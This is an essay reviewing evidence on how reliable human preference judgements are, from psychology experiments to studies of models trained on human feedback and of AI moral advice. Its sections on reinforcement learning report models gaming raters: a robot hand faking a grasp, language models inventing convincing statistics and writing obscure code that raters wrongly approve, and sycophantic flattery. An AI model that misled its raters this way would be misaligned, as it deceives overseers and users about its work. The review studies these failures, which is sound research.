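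JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, a teaching guide to the experiment, gives the researchers' explanation that looking for reasons probably drew the students' attention to features that were easy to notice but had little to do with quality. Chunkiness is easy to describe, for example, so a student might write that she likes chunky jam and then rate the chunky jams higher to match. In a second study, 243 students chose among college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others assessed every feature of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither.

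Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) considered the objection that a preference formed after reflection might be better informed. They let students choose a poster to take home, and those who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their posters a few weeks later. This is better evidence that analysing reasons can lead to worse choices than disagreement with experts is, because a student can reasonably like a jam that experts don't.

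The jam experiment was small, and agreement with experts is only an indirect measure of whether someone chose well. Repeating it with several hundred people would give more persuasive evidence. The nearest thing to an independent check is a related experiment by Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine (1999), in which basketball fans predicted the results of real games. Those who analysed their reasons correctly predicted fewer winners. Together these studies make it plausible that explaining a judgement can harm it, but they don't show that thinking is generally a bad way to decide. The students were judging familiar things and had to invent their own reasons on the spot. Bisson's judges received reasons worked out in advance, and those did no measurable harm.

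### Explaining a choice one did not make

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested whether people would invent reasons for choices they never made. They showed participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation. In some trials, they used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

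People failed to notice most of the swaps. They then explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected, and some mentioned features that only that face had. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had originally chosen wasn't wearing any. The researchers called the effect choice blindness. Members of the same group later found it in shoppers who tasted jam and smelled tea.

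The experiment gives a reason to doubt stated reasons, because the man with the earrings can't have been reporting what led to his choice. He was sincere, and his explanation sounded like the ones people gave for choices they had really made. A developer who asks raters to justify each preference may therefore collect sensible explanations that have little to do with why the raters chose. She could still use the explanations to catch raters who hadn't read the answers, but she couldn't safely train a model on them as an account of what people value.

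This result also counts against the idea that people have settled preferences that their choices reveal. Someone who firmly preferred one face should have objected when given the other. In a later experiment by the same group, people who had accepted a swapped face tended to choose that face when they saw the pair again, so the false feedback seems to have changed their preferences. This supports Ghafouri and colleagues' worry that raters make up some preferences because a form requires them.

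Less drastic explanations are that the person had a real but weak preference, or forgot the face a few seconds later. Most readers would probably also notice if someone replaced the practical plan for the grieving mother with the vague answer about professional support. The experiment is most worrying for close pairs, where a rater could defend either choice equally well. Collecting preferences without reasons avoids the invented explanations, but the choice itself may still be nearly random.

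### Lectures that please and lectures that teach

In 1973 Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly published an experiment that seems to illustrate Aristotle's warning about awe. They hired an actor, introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour, and had him lecture on game theory in the education of physicians. He knew nothing about the subject, and the researchers had coached him to fill the talk with contradictions, invented words and irrelevant jokes, and to deliver it with warmth and confidence. His audiences, which included psychiatrists, psychologists and educators, gave him mostly favourable ratings.

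The study had no comparison group that heard a sound lecture on the same topic, so it can't show how much the ratings would have risen with sound content. The audiences knew about education but not game theory, so they were in much the same position as the novices who judged calculus.

Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad repeated the experiment in 2014 with the original recording. Their students also rated the lecture highly, but when asked whether they had learned anything, most did not claim that they had. They had enjoyed a funny talk, and their ratings reflected that. The original audiences may therefore have been less gullible than they seemed, and the fault may lie partly with a questionnaire that let people express enjoyment when the researchers wanted to know about content. A developer who asks which answer users "like" could make the same mistake.

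Asking students directly how much they learned doesn't always solve the problem. Louis Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) compared two ways of teaching introductory physics at Harvard. One group worked on problems together before the instructor explained the solutions. The other listened to a polished lecture on the same material, with the same handouts. The groups swapped for the next topic, so every student experienced both methods. After each class, the students said how much they felt they had learned and took a test.

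The students scored higher after the classes in which they worked on problems, but felt they had learned more from the lectures. The researchers suggest that students took the effort of solving problems as a sign that they were learning badly, and the smoothness of the lecture as a sign that they were learning well. Beginners also find it hard to tell what they have failed to understand. The experiment covered only two topics at one selective university, so the gap might be larger or smaller elsewhere. But the students were randomly assigned to groups and took the same tests, so the experiment is much stronger evidence than the Dr Fox lecture.

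These students were judging their own experience, but they could still be wrong about how much they had learned. Aristotle said that the person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder does. A student at the end of a class has not yet used what she was taught, and she will find out how much she learned when she has to solve a problem alone. A user who rates a chatbot's explanation as soon as she has read it has not used it yet either.

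### Formulas against impressions

In a meta-analysis, Nathan Kuncel and colleagues (2013) found that formulas predicted applicants' later performance better than experts did, both at work and in education. They were testing a belief that employers and universities often hold, that an experienced person can read an application and sense what a formula would miss. The experts formed an overall impression from test scores, grades and interview ratings, while the formulas gave each item a fixed weight and added them up. The formulas did better even when the experts knew the job and the organisation well.

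Part of the reason is that people are inconsistent. A recruiter may give most weight to the interview on Monday and to the grades on Friday, while a formula uses the same weights every time. It may therefore be possible to improve on an expert using only the expert's own judgements.

In a 1970 paper, Lewis Goldberg used data from clinical psychologists who had judged whether patients were psychotic or neurotic from their scores on a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, he found the formula, a weighted sum of the questionnaire scores, that best reproduced that psychologist's judgements, without using the true diagnoses. When he compared both with the true diagnoses, the formula was on average slightly more accurate than the psychologist it imitated.

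An example with invented numbers shows how a copy can beat the original. Suppose a psychologist has a consistent way of weighing symptoms, and that applying it perfectly would give judgements that correlate with the true diagnoses at 0.6. She doesn't apply it perfectly, because she gets tired, remembers her last patient, or misreads a score. Her actual judgements correlate with her own method at 0.8. If her lapses have nothing to do with the true diagnosis, her judgements correlate with it at

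0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

A formula that recovers her method without the lapses reaches 0.6. It can't do better, however many of her judgements it learns from, because it removes her random error but keeps her systematic error. If she gives too much weight to a dramatic symptom that is a poor guide to the diagnosis, the formula will too, in every case.

The formula also leaves out anything a psychologist notices that isn't in the questionnaire. In the standard example, from the psychologist Paul Meehl, a formula may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every Friday, but someone who knows that he broke his leg on Thursday will predict better. Goldberg's psychologists had only the questionnaire scores, so they had little opportunity to use this kind of knowledge. The comparison might have turned out differently if they had been able to interview the patients.

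Goldberg's formula is the closest precedent in research on human judgement for a reward model. A developer fits a reward model to raters' choices without knowing which answers are better, and the model may be more consistent than any of the raters. This consistency helps to explain how hasty ratings can lead to useful outputs. But if the raters share a taste for confident answers, the model will consistently score those answers higher.

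A reward model is riskier than Goldberg's formula for two reasons. Goldberg chose which scores went into his formula, so anyone could see how much weight each one carried. A reward model finds its own cues in the text, which may include some nobody would have allowed, such as length. Goldberg's patients were also not trying to get a particular diagnosis from the formula, whereas a developer trains the language model to produce whatever the reward model scores highly.

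Comparative judgement combines the choices of many assessors, which removes some of the error that Goldberg's method leaves. It doesn't remove a bias that nearly all the assessors share, like the examiners' dislike of blank answers.

### Conditions for trusting a bare preference

Expertise explains some of the difference between the good and bad results, since people who knew no calculus could not rank explanations of it and people who knew no game theory enjoyed Dr Fox's lecture. But it can't explain all of the difference, because experienced recruiters did worse than simple formulas. Judges also do better when they can see the quality they are judging than when they have to predict it. A student's explanation of a derivative shows the assessor most of what they want to evaluate, whereas an application contains only clues to how someone will perform in two years' time, and a lecture gives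 its audience little idea of what they will remember next week.

The successful judges also had an easier task. They made one choice between two things, had no personal interest in the result, and worked in groups whose members had different habits. Recruiters have to combine several kinds of information in their heads, usually with only one or two colleagues to correct them. Students who compared their own work with someone else's lost their impartiality completely, though they had the same knowledge and the same simple task as before.

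Some of the contrast may come from how researchers measured success. They mostly checked comparative judgement and jam tasting against expert opinion, grades or other tests taken at about the same time, but they checked recruiters' judgements against what applicants later did, which is a harder standard. Assessors who rank explanations well might look less impressive if researchers tested a year later which students could still use the idea.

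For many requests, the quality of a chatbot's answer depends partly on what a rater can see in it and partly on what happens after someone uses it. A rater who has children can see that the plan for the grieving mother is clear, kind and suited to a six-year-old, and several such raters would probably agree for good reasons. But to find out whether the boy is less frightened at bedtime, a developer would have to ask the mother some weeks later.

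## Experiments on models trained from human preferences

Computer games keep score, so a researcher can use them to check how well people judge a program's play without waiting weeks. She hides the score, trains the program on people's choices between clips of its play, and then looks at the score to see what it learned. Early experiments of this kind went well, but results became more mixed when researchers moved on to tasks in which mistakes are harder to see.

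### Robots and video games

People can recognise a simulated robot's backflip even if they could never control its joints. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used such judgements in place of a written reward to train Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that began by moving at random. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the clip closer to a backflip. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, and a learning algorithm adjusted Hopper's movements to raise the score the model gave them. The program then showed the person clips of the new movements, mainly choosing pairs on which several versions of the reward model disagreed. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could do repeated backflips and land upright each time.

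OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand for comparison. Their formula rewarded the robot for rolling backward, and gave more reward the higher it was. This worked, but they thought the flips were much less elegant than those learned from preferences. They were judging their own work on taste, so this is weak evidence that preferences produced better flips, though the time saved is easier to accept.

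Christiano and colleagues ran a firmer test, training programs on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games with the true reward hidden. On the robotics tasks, 700 comparisons gave results nearly as good as training on the true reward. Each Atari game took 5,500 comparisons, or about five hours of a person's time, and the results varied. In the racing game Enduro, points come from overtaking, which an untrained program rarely does by chance. Raters also favoured clips in which the car was catching up with others, and the program trained on their choices outscored one trained on the points with the researchers' standard algorithm. In Q*bert, the program trained on human preferences never got past the first level. The researchers suspect that short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

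The researchers gave the raters in these tests a definition of success, though they didn't give one to the programs. They told raters to pick the clip in which "better things happen", and listed what counted as better. For Hopper's ordinary task, raters were told to prefer the robot that moved further to the right, and to break near-ties by height. Before rating a game, they played it for five minutes. Most of the experiments therefore show that people can pass on a known criterion by comparing examples. The backflip experiment is closer to judgement without a definition, although the researchers gave that feedback themselves and knew exactly what they were looking for.

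In a separate test, Christiano and colleagues examined the timing of feedback. They replaced the raters with a program that chose whichever clip earned the higher true reward. When they collected all of its comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but didn't score any, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while a program learns.

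In the same project, the researchers wanted a robot hand to grasp an object. The hand instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The reward came solely from the raters' choices. The raters knew what a grasp was, but they saw a flat image in which a real grasp and an apparent one looked alike. Lang and colleagues later called this kind of behavior deceptive inflation. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

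### Summaries of online posts

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the same method to text. Its models summarised posts from the discussion site Reddit in fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). In one post, a nervous 20-year-old asks for advice about his first ever date, a cycle ride to the beach with a girl. A model trained only to imitate human summaries left out the cycling, his nerves and that he had never been on a date, while a model trained on preferences included all three.

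The training data contained 64,832 comparisons, which took raters thousands of hours. In an earlier project, raters had approved summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor, so Stiennon and colleagues put much more effort into their own raters. They gave the raters practice comparisons, explained which summary the researchers had chosen and why, answered questions in a shared chat room, and dismissed those who did worst.

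The raters' written instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style. They included no rule for trading one quality against another, which raters were expected to learn through practice and feedback. The raters learned the standard partly from a description and partly from corrected examples, much as Zagzebski thinks people learn whom to admire. On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time. Agreement among researchers rose to about 95 per cent when they discussed the summaries first. This fits Aristotle's view that citizens judge well together because they pool what each has noticed, though discussion can also lead people to adopt one another's mistakes.

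Training on preferences made a large difference. Raters preferred the summaries of a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. For an imitation-trained model ten times its size, the figure was 43 per cent. The human summaries were a modest standard, since Reddit users had written them for their own posts and raters gave only 23 per cent of them full marks. Some of the gain also came from the preference-trained models writing longer summaries. After correcting for length, Stiennon and colleagues still found that raters preferred a larger preference-trained model's summaries to the human ones about 65 per cent of the time.

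Some of the advantage may come from the additional human work rather than from the use of comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford to have people write an equally expensive set of high-quality summaries for a model to imitate, so the experiment doesn't show that comparisons are the best use of raters' time.

To test what happens when training pushes the reward too far, they also used an earlier reward model to train a series of summarisers, each optimised more heavily than the last, and asked people to compare the outputs with the human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse even though the reward model predicted that people would like them better. Eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Gao and colleagues later measured this rise and fall in detail, but with a reward model in place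 of human raters.

Overoptimisation also affects hand-written measures such as ROUGE, which scores a summary by how many words and phrases it shares with a human-written one. When Stiennon and colleagues used ROUGE to choose among many candidate summaries, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they used the learned reward. ROUGE agreed with raters on about 57 per cent of comparisons between summaries by imitation-trained models, but on only about 50 per cent, no better than chance, when the summaries came from preference-trained models. So a formula that captures little of what people want leaves less room for improvement before overoptimisation begins.

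To examine what the reward model had learned, the researchers then swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that the wrong person did the cheating or the lending. The larger reward model preferred the original 97 per cent of the time. But it was biased towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76 per cent of the time, while the reward model preferred it only 63 per cent of the time. The model favoured long summaries more than the raters it had learned from did, so retraining the raters would not have removed the whole bias.

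### From one task to general assistants

Raters of a general assistant have to judge many kinds of output, such as recipes, apologies, tax advice and computer programs, rather than only summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) used human preferences to train InstructGPT from OpenAI's GPT-3, a model originally trained only to continue text. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 with 175 billion, more than a hundred times its size.

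Raters preferred the large InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time. InstructGPT had some of this advantage because GPT-3 had not been told what kind of text to produce. When the researchers first gave GPT-3 a few examples of instructions with good answers, the figure fell to 71 per cent. On the Bradley–Terry scale, these rates correspond to leads of 1.7 and 0.9 points respectively, so the examples closed about half of the gap. Ouyang and colleagues also found that InstructGPT followed explicit constraints more reliably, which raters can check by reading.

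These percentages measure what raters liked, which may include confident mistakes. They show that preference training brought the outputs closer to what raters wanted than making the model a hundred times larger did, but they don't show how much of what raters wanted was good.

Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had raters judge helpfulness and harmfulness in separate conversations. In some, raters chose the more helpful and honest of two answers. In others, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer. The researchers expected human feedback to be most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to formalise. They still gave raters some explicit guidance, telling them that "lying isn't helpful" and to reward only answers that were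 honest as well as helpful. They presume that this is why their models became somewhat more honest.

About 20 people supplied around 80 per cent of the comparisons. The researchers assessed these raters mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, and did not use agreement about which answers were better. They conjectured that people who write well and ask interesting questions also judge well. This is a plausible way to find good judges without defining good judgement, but it leaves open whether eloquent raters are also more easily impressed by eloquence.

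*Constitutional AI* (2022), a later paper by much of the same group, reports that preference training made the models much better at following instructions, and that a model trained on both kinds of comparison was significantly more harmless than one trained on helpfulness alone. People who compare answers for helpfulness evidently don't convey everything they care about, so a developer who wants a second quality has to ask for it. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on data of this design and found that combining both kinds of comparison into one score creates a difficulty of its own.

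### Approval without correctness

An obvious way to look for a gap between what raters like and what is good is to check whether they approve of wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers that a model gave before and after it was trained, on two tasks with answer keys. Each test used 250 questions, and the raters didn't know which version of the model had produced an answer.

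In the reading task, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. The 35 raters were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens long, and most people would need about 15 minutes to read it. People with no time limit had established the correct answers.

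In the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem. They could run it and write their own tests. The answer key was a set of tests, 34 on average, and a correct program had to pass them all. In both tasks, raters earned more for correct decisions.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, using a different reward model for each. One reward model learned from people's judgements of arguments about the same kind of question, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two unnamed models. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They noticed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests in the set. This rule predicted the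 raters' verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) nearly as well as one rater's verdict predicted another's (0.63), and better than correctness did (0.49).

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in answers approved | Raters' errors, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements on the same kind of task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
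| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training raised approval in every case, while correctness hardly changed. The last column gives the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that raters accepted. It covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares two wrong answers to the same question. In the first row, the raters ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. Between 71 and 90 per cent of raters, depending on the setting, made more errors after the model was trained, so the increase was not due to a few gullible people. The raters had not become careless either, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions, took slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly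 more tests for them.

The models' outputs show how this happened. The untrained model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss because they strayed off topic or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, the model defended one answer consistently and invented more convincing evidence. When asked how open access to academic journals affects publishers, it produced a series of economic statistics, and a rater wrote that they indicated the answer was correct. The trained programming model wrote programs that were hard to follow, so raters had to rely on their own tests. Some wrong programs passed all of those tests, including one that failed nearly three-quarters of the tests in the answer key.

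When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for actual correctness, it became more accurate and misled raters far less often when it was wrong. This suggests that the reward caused the problem. They also tried to catch misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe had been almost perfect at detecting a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on these programs. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) interprets such a result as the probe failing to carry over from one task to another. A different probe might still find some internal sign of the model's errors.

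Raters may also approve an answer because it agrees with them. Wen and colleagues cite Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) for evidence that people approve flawed answers that are sycophantic, and that training an assistant to be helpful makes it more sycophantic. Sharma's main experiments used natural prompts, and the model was sycophantic without being told to be. In the part of the study that tested whether the model could mislead people, the prompt told it to deceive them, so the main experiments bear more directly on ordinary preference training. Suppose a user writes that antibiotics cleared up her cold, and a rater who believes the same about his own colds compares a reply that agrees with her and one that corrects her. If raters like him choose the agreeable reply even slightly more often, training will produce more agreement.

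### A failed replication

Wen and colleagues presented their training as standard practice. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll planned to build on the study and began by running its code, as they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). Their retrained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time. Wen and colleagues' starting model answered B in 88.5 per cent of cases. This was obvious from counting the answers across many questions, but no rater could have discovered it from a single answer.

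When they looked for the cause, they found that the code cut each passage to about 480 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o, a more capable model, judged that 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened passages did not contain enough to settle the question. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the model's argument without the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't tell whether it was right. Neither restriction appears in the original paper.

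Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with Chatbot Arena preferences in a more realistic setup. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, used a newer model that could handle the length, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose during training from 49 to 72 per cent. They report that in the original study it had gone from about 52 to about 50 per cent, the score expected from guessing between two answers.

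Chandna and colleagues also ran the improved setup with the passages cut again and hidden from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the evidence accounted for most of the difference. In their repeat of the original experiment, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, but here it did not. They take this as a second sign that the original result is fragile, because changing the model or prompt was enough to remove it. Their definition of reward hacking requires accuracy to fall. But Wen and colleagues described approval rising without correctness rising, and a model that earns more reward while its accuracy stays at chance still fits that description. Only human raters could show whether the model's arguments had also become more misleading.

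The replication covered only one of the three training setups and didn't repeat the study with raters, partly because each run occupied eight expensive processors for about three days. In the programming experiment, Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and that programs could not exceed 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but they didn't rerun the experiment. The programming reward also came from tests, which are a weak check, so the result applies to preferences only to the extent that raters judge programs in the same shallow way.

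Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, since people in practice often can't check an answer against a long source. That is true of many raters, and it makes the experiment a reasonable model of a developer who collects hurried judgements of answers about documents nobody has read. But the experiment doesn't test standard practice, because a competent developer would at least let the model read the document.

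The raters' error rates are still valid measurements. People accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, and unlike the reward model, they could see the passage. But the replication undermines the claim that ordinary preference training produces such models by default. Chandna and colleagues accept that the danger is plausible and say it has already appeared in products trained on feedback from their own users. The best-known case is the flattering version of ChatGPT in 2025. Paid raters have less reason than users to enjoy flattery, so evidence about one group may not apply to the other.

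### Giving raters more time, tools and help

A developer could respond to these results by helping her raters judge better. The kind of help that works depends on why they were making mistakes.

Three minutes is too short to check an argument against a passage that takes fifteen minutes to read, so more time should help a rater who has the passage. But in the same study, the people whose judgements trained the first reading reward model were told to do their best without a time limit, and the model trained on that reward still misled later raters as badly as the other model did. The reward model didn't have the passage, so it could not reproduce whatever care those people had taken. A developer who pays for slow, careful judgements needs to give the reward model the evidence those judgements are based on.

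Tools to help raters gave mixed results. The white lines stopped the false grasp because they showed raters what the flat image had hidden. Wen's programmers could run the code, which seems a more powerful tool, yet they approved nearly half of the wrong programs after the model was trained. Running a program shows only what it does on the inputs the rater thinks of. Suppose a program is meant to find the largest number in a list, and it starts with 0 as the largest so far. It works on every list that contains a positive number, so a rater who tries 3, 8 and 5 will approve it. A list of only negative numbers would expose the mistake. Training that rewards a model for passing easy tests leaves this sort of error in place.

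Stiennon and colleagues used a simpler aid. Before raters saw a post, they read the summary alone and wrote down what they took it to mean. This revealed summaries that would confuse someone who had read nothing else, because a reader who already knows the story tends to fill in gaps without noticing them. Taking the majority verdict of three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 per cent, but the team still usually collected one judgement per pair, to cover as many pairs as possible. Discarding the less reliable raters' work didn't improve the reward model. A majority vote would have helped less with the fake grasp, because it would have fooled three people watching from the same angle as easily as one.

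AI systems can also help people to judge. Wen and colleagues list several forms of assistance: dividing a task into smaller parts, generating test cases, writing critiques of an answer, and having two models debate it. They cite McAleese and colleagues (2024), who found AI critics useful for catching bugs in AI-written code, and Khan and colleagues (2024), who found that debate led to more truthful answers. With a critic, the rater checks a possible error instead of searching for one. That is much easier in the case of the list, because the rater only has to try the negative numbers that the critic suggests. It helps less with an invented statistic, because a rater who can't verify the statistic may also be unable to verify the critic's complaint about it.

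Wen and colleagues object that, apart from a 2022 study of critiques by Saunders and colleagues, most of this research didn't test its methods on subtle, misleading errors. An aid that catches ordinary errors could still miss the ones that survive training. Before training, many of the wrong programs had errors that the raters knew to look for, such as reading past the end of a list. Training made those errors rarer, and the remaining errors were harder to find. A fair test of an aid would therefore use outputs from a model already trained on raters' judgments, preferably those of raters who had the same aid.

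### Which tasks suited preferences

The clearest evidence comes from experiments that kept the task the same and changed what the judge could see. With a flat image, the robot hand learned to pose beside the object, and the white lines stopped this. When the reward model didn't have the passage, accuracy in Chandna's improved setup stayed near chance, and with the passage it reached 72 per cent. In both cases, people's preferences were good enough to train on, provided that the person or model applying them had the evidence.

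This also explains most of the successes. A rater can see the whole backflip in a clip, and can check a two-sentence summary against a Reddit post in a minute or two. The difficulty of doing the task matters much less. Few people could write the commands for a backflip, whereas most people could answer the reading questions correctly if they had time to read the passage. Preferences worked for the backflip and failed for the reading questions because it was difficult to make a failed backflip look convincing but easy to do so with a wrong answer.

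The studies also differ in how they measured success. Results in Christiano's games and on Wen's questions could be checked without relying on the raters. Stiennon and Ouyang measured how much people preferred the outputs, so outputs with flaws that all the raters missed could count as improvements. This is a minor worry for the summaries, because people also scored them for accuracy against the posts, and the preference-trained models did better on that too. It is more serious for a general assistant, because some of its responses are as easy to judge as a summary, while others are as hard to judge as an answer about the law in an unfamiliar country, and a single preference rate doesn't separate the two.

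The experiments also used older and smaller models than today's leading ones. Wen's models came from 2023 and had seven billion parameters, and the leading models are now far more capable. A more capable model can more often earn approval by giving the right answer, but its wrong answers will probably also be more convincing. The experiments don't show which effect is larger.

A single answer can contain parts of both kinds. If the chatbot that advised the grieving mother had added that a study of 400 bereaved children found that using the word "died" reduces nightmares by a third, a rater could still see that the plan was kind and easy to follow, but would have to look for the study to find out whether it existed. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* points out that only someone who checks can tell whether an answer is sourced or just looks sourced, and that preference training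 usually skips checking because it is expensive. A developer could let raters judge the tone and clarity of such an answer and have another person or a program look up its citations.

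## How readers and experts rate AI moral advice and writing

Nobody can look up whether a piece of moral advice is wise or a poem is good, so researchers have mostly asked people which text they prefer or how highly they rate it. In several studies, people preferred an AI's text to a human's or rated it higher. It may have been better, or people may have liked it because it was fluent, agreeable or easy to read.

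### Moral explanations and advice columns

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues asked 286 US adults to compare ten pairs of short passages. Each passage explained why an act, such as robbing someone at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or wasn't wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and a student in an introductory philosophy course wrote the other. The researchers didn't mention a computer at this stage, and only seven participants guessed that one was involved. For each pair, participants answered ten questions, including which responder was more virtuous and which response they agreed with more.

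Participants favoured GPT-4 on seven of the ten questions, including virtue, fairness and trustworthiness, but not on compassion. Aharoni and colleagues report a large effect (*r* = 0.64), but this measures how consistently people leaned towards GPT-4 rather than by how much. Averaged over all the questions, a typical participant chose GPT-4's passage in only 1.4 more of the ten pairs than the student's. The margin was three pairs for intelligence and one for virtue.

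The researchers picked the best answers from 68 students but used GPT-4's first attempt, so the selection favoured the students. But a few sentences by a beginner are not a demanding standard, and GPT-4's passages were about a quarter longer. The student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent man, and GPT-4 wrote that he had violated the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy. Both condemned the robbery, so a rater who chose GPT-4's passage preferred its explanation, or perhaps just its vocabulary.

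When participants later learned that a computer had written one passage in each pair, 80 per cent of them identified it more than half the time, and many mentioned word choice and length. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to the study, argues that style accounts for the ratings, and the experiment can't rule this out. General enthusiasm for computers can't explain the ratings, though, because almost no participants suspected that a computer was involved before they were told.

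Professional columnists are a harder comparison. In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) showed each of 404 people one reader's question with a columnist's answer and ChatGPT's. On average, people found ChatGPT's answer more balanced, complete and empathetic. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared a newer model, GPT-4o, with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist, an advice column in the *New York Times*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and considered GPT-4o's more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, though not more nuanced. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that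 such tests should be treated with some skepticism, given how difficult the column's questions are.

In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) asked 100 members of the public, 69 business students, and a panel of academics and clergy to judge replies to 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4's release. The judges did not know who had written each reply. The researchers gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that raters would not simply be choosing between two styles. They note that lay raters may miss subtle flaws, and that GPT-4o's training data may have overlapped with some of the columns.

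Some judges rated single pieces of advice for usefulness on a seven-point scale. GPT-4 led by 0.11 points, too small a gap to distinguish from no difference. Others saw both pieces and chose the more useful one. The public chose GPT-4's advice 60 per cent of the time, the business students 51 per cent and the experts 55 per cent. There were only 11 experts, so the figure for experts like them could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. The experts' result is the best evidence of the group that the advice itself was good, because a difference in style can't explain it. It shows only that this panel had no strong preference against AI advice, not that experts prefer it.

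In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, a larger panel of 43 licensed mental health clinicians rated psychological advice given to readers of a newspaper column, without knowing which answers came from an AI. On a five-point scale, they gave the AI 3.5 for emotional empathy and the human expert 3.1. They also rated the AI slightly higher for scientific quality, but that difference was not statistically significant. Clinicians can recognise advice that contradicts what they know about grief or anxiety, so these ratings are some evidence that the AI's advice contained no obvious errors. However, the judges in all of these studies were reading about other people's problems, so they did not experience the consequences of following the advice.

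### Advice that flatters

People who ask about their own conflicts have more reason to enjoy being agreed with. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people consulted an AI model that either flattered them or didn't. Those who used the flattering model rated its answers higher in quality, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. They were also less willing to take steps to repair the conflict.

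People are sometimes right to refuse to make peace. A woman whose brother has stolen from her may owe him no apology, and good advice would tell her so. But the researchers also found that the flattering model's answers were less likely to mention the other person or address their point of view. They suggest that this may be why its users became less willing to make amends. Few people would defend a general policy of leaving the other person out of advice about a quarrel. So the higher-rated advice fell short by a standard that the people who preferred it would probably accept, and we can see this without a complete definition of good advice.

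A rater hired to judge a stranger's quarrel has less reason to enjoy the flattery, but could still be persuaded by a weak argument. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* describes an experiment in which researchers asked ChatGPT, in different wordings, whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five. Some answers argued for the sacrifice and others against it. The researchers gave one answer to each of 1,851 US residents and analysed the 767 who could later correctly identify the adviser and the advice. The advice still influenced their judgement. If the dilemma has a right answer, ChatGPT's advice must have moved some of these people towards the wrong one.

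### Poems that are easy to like

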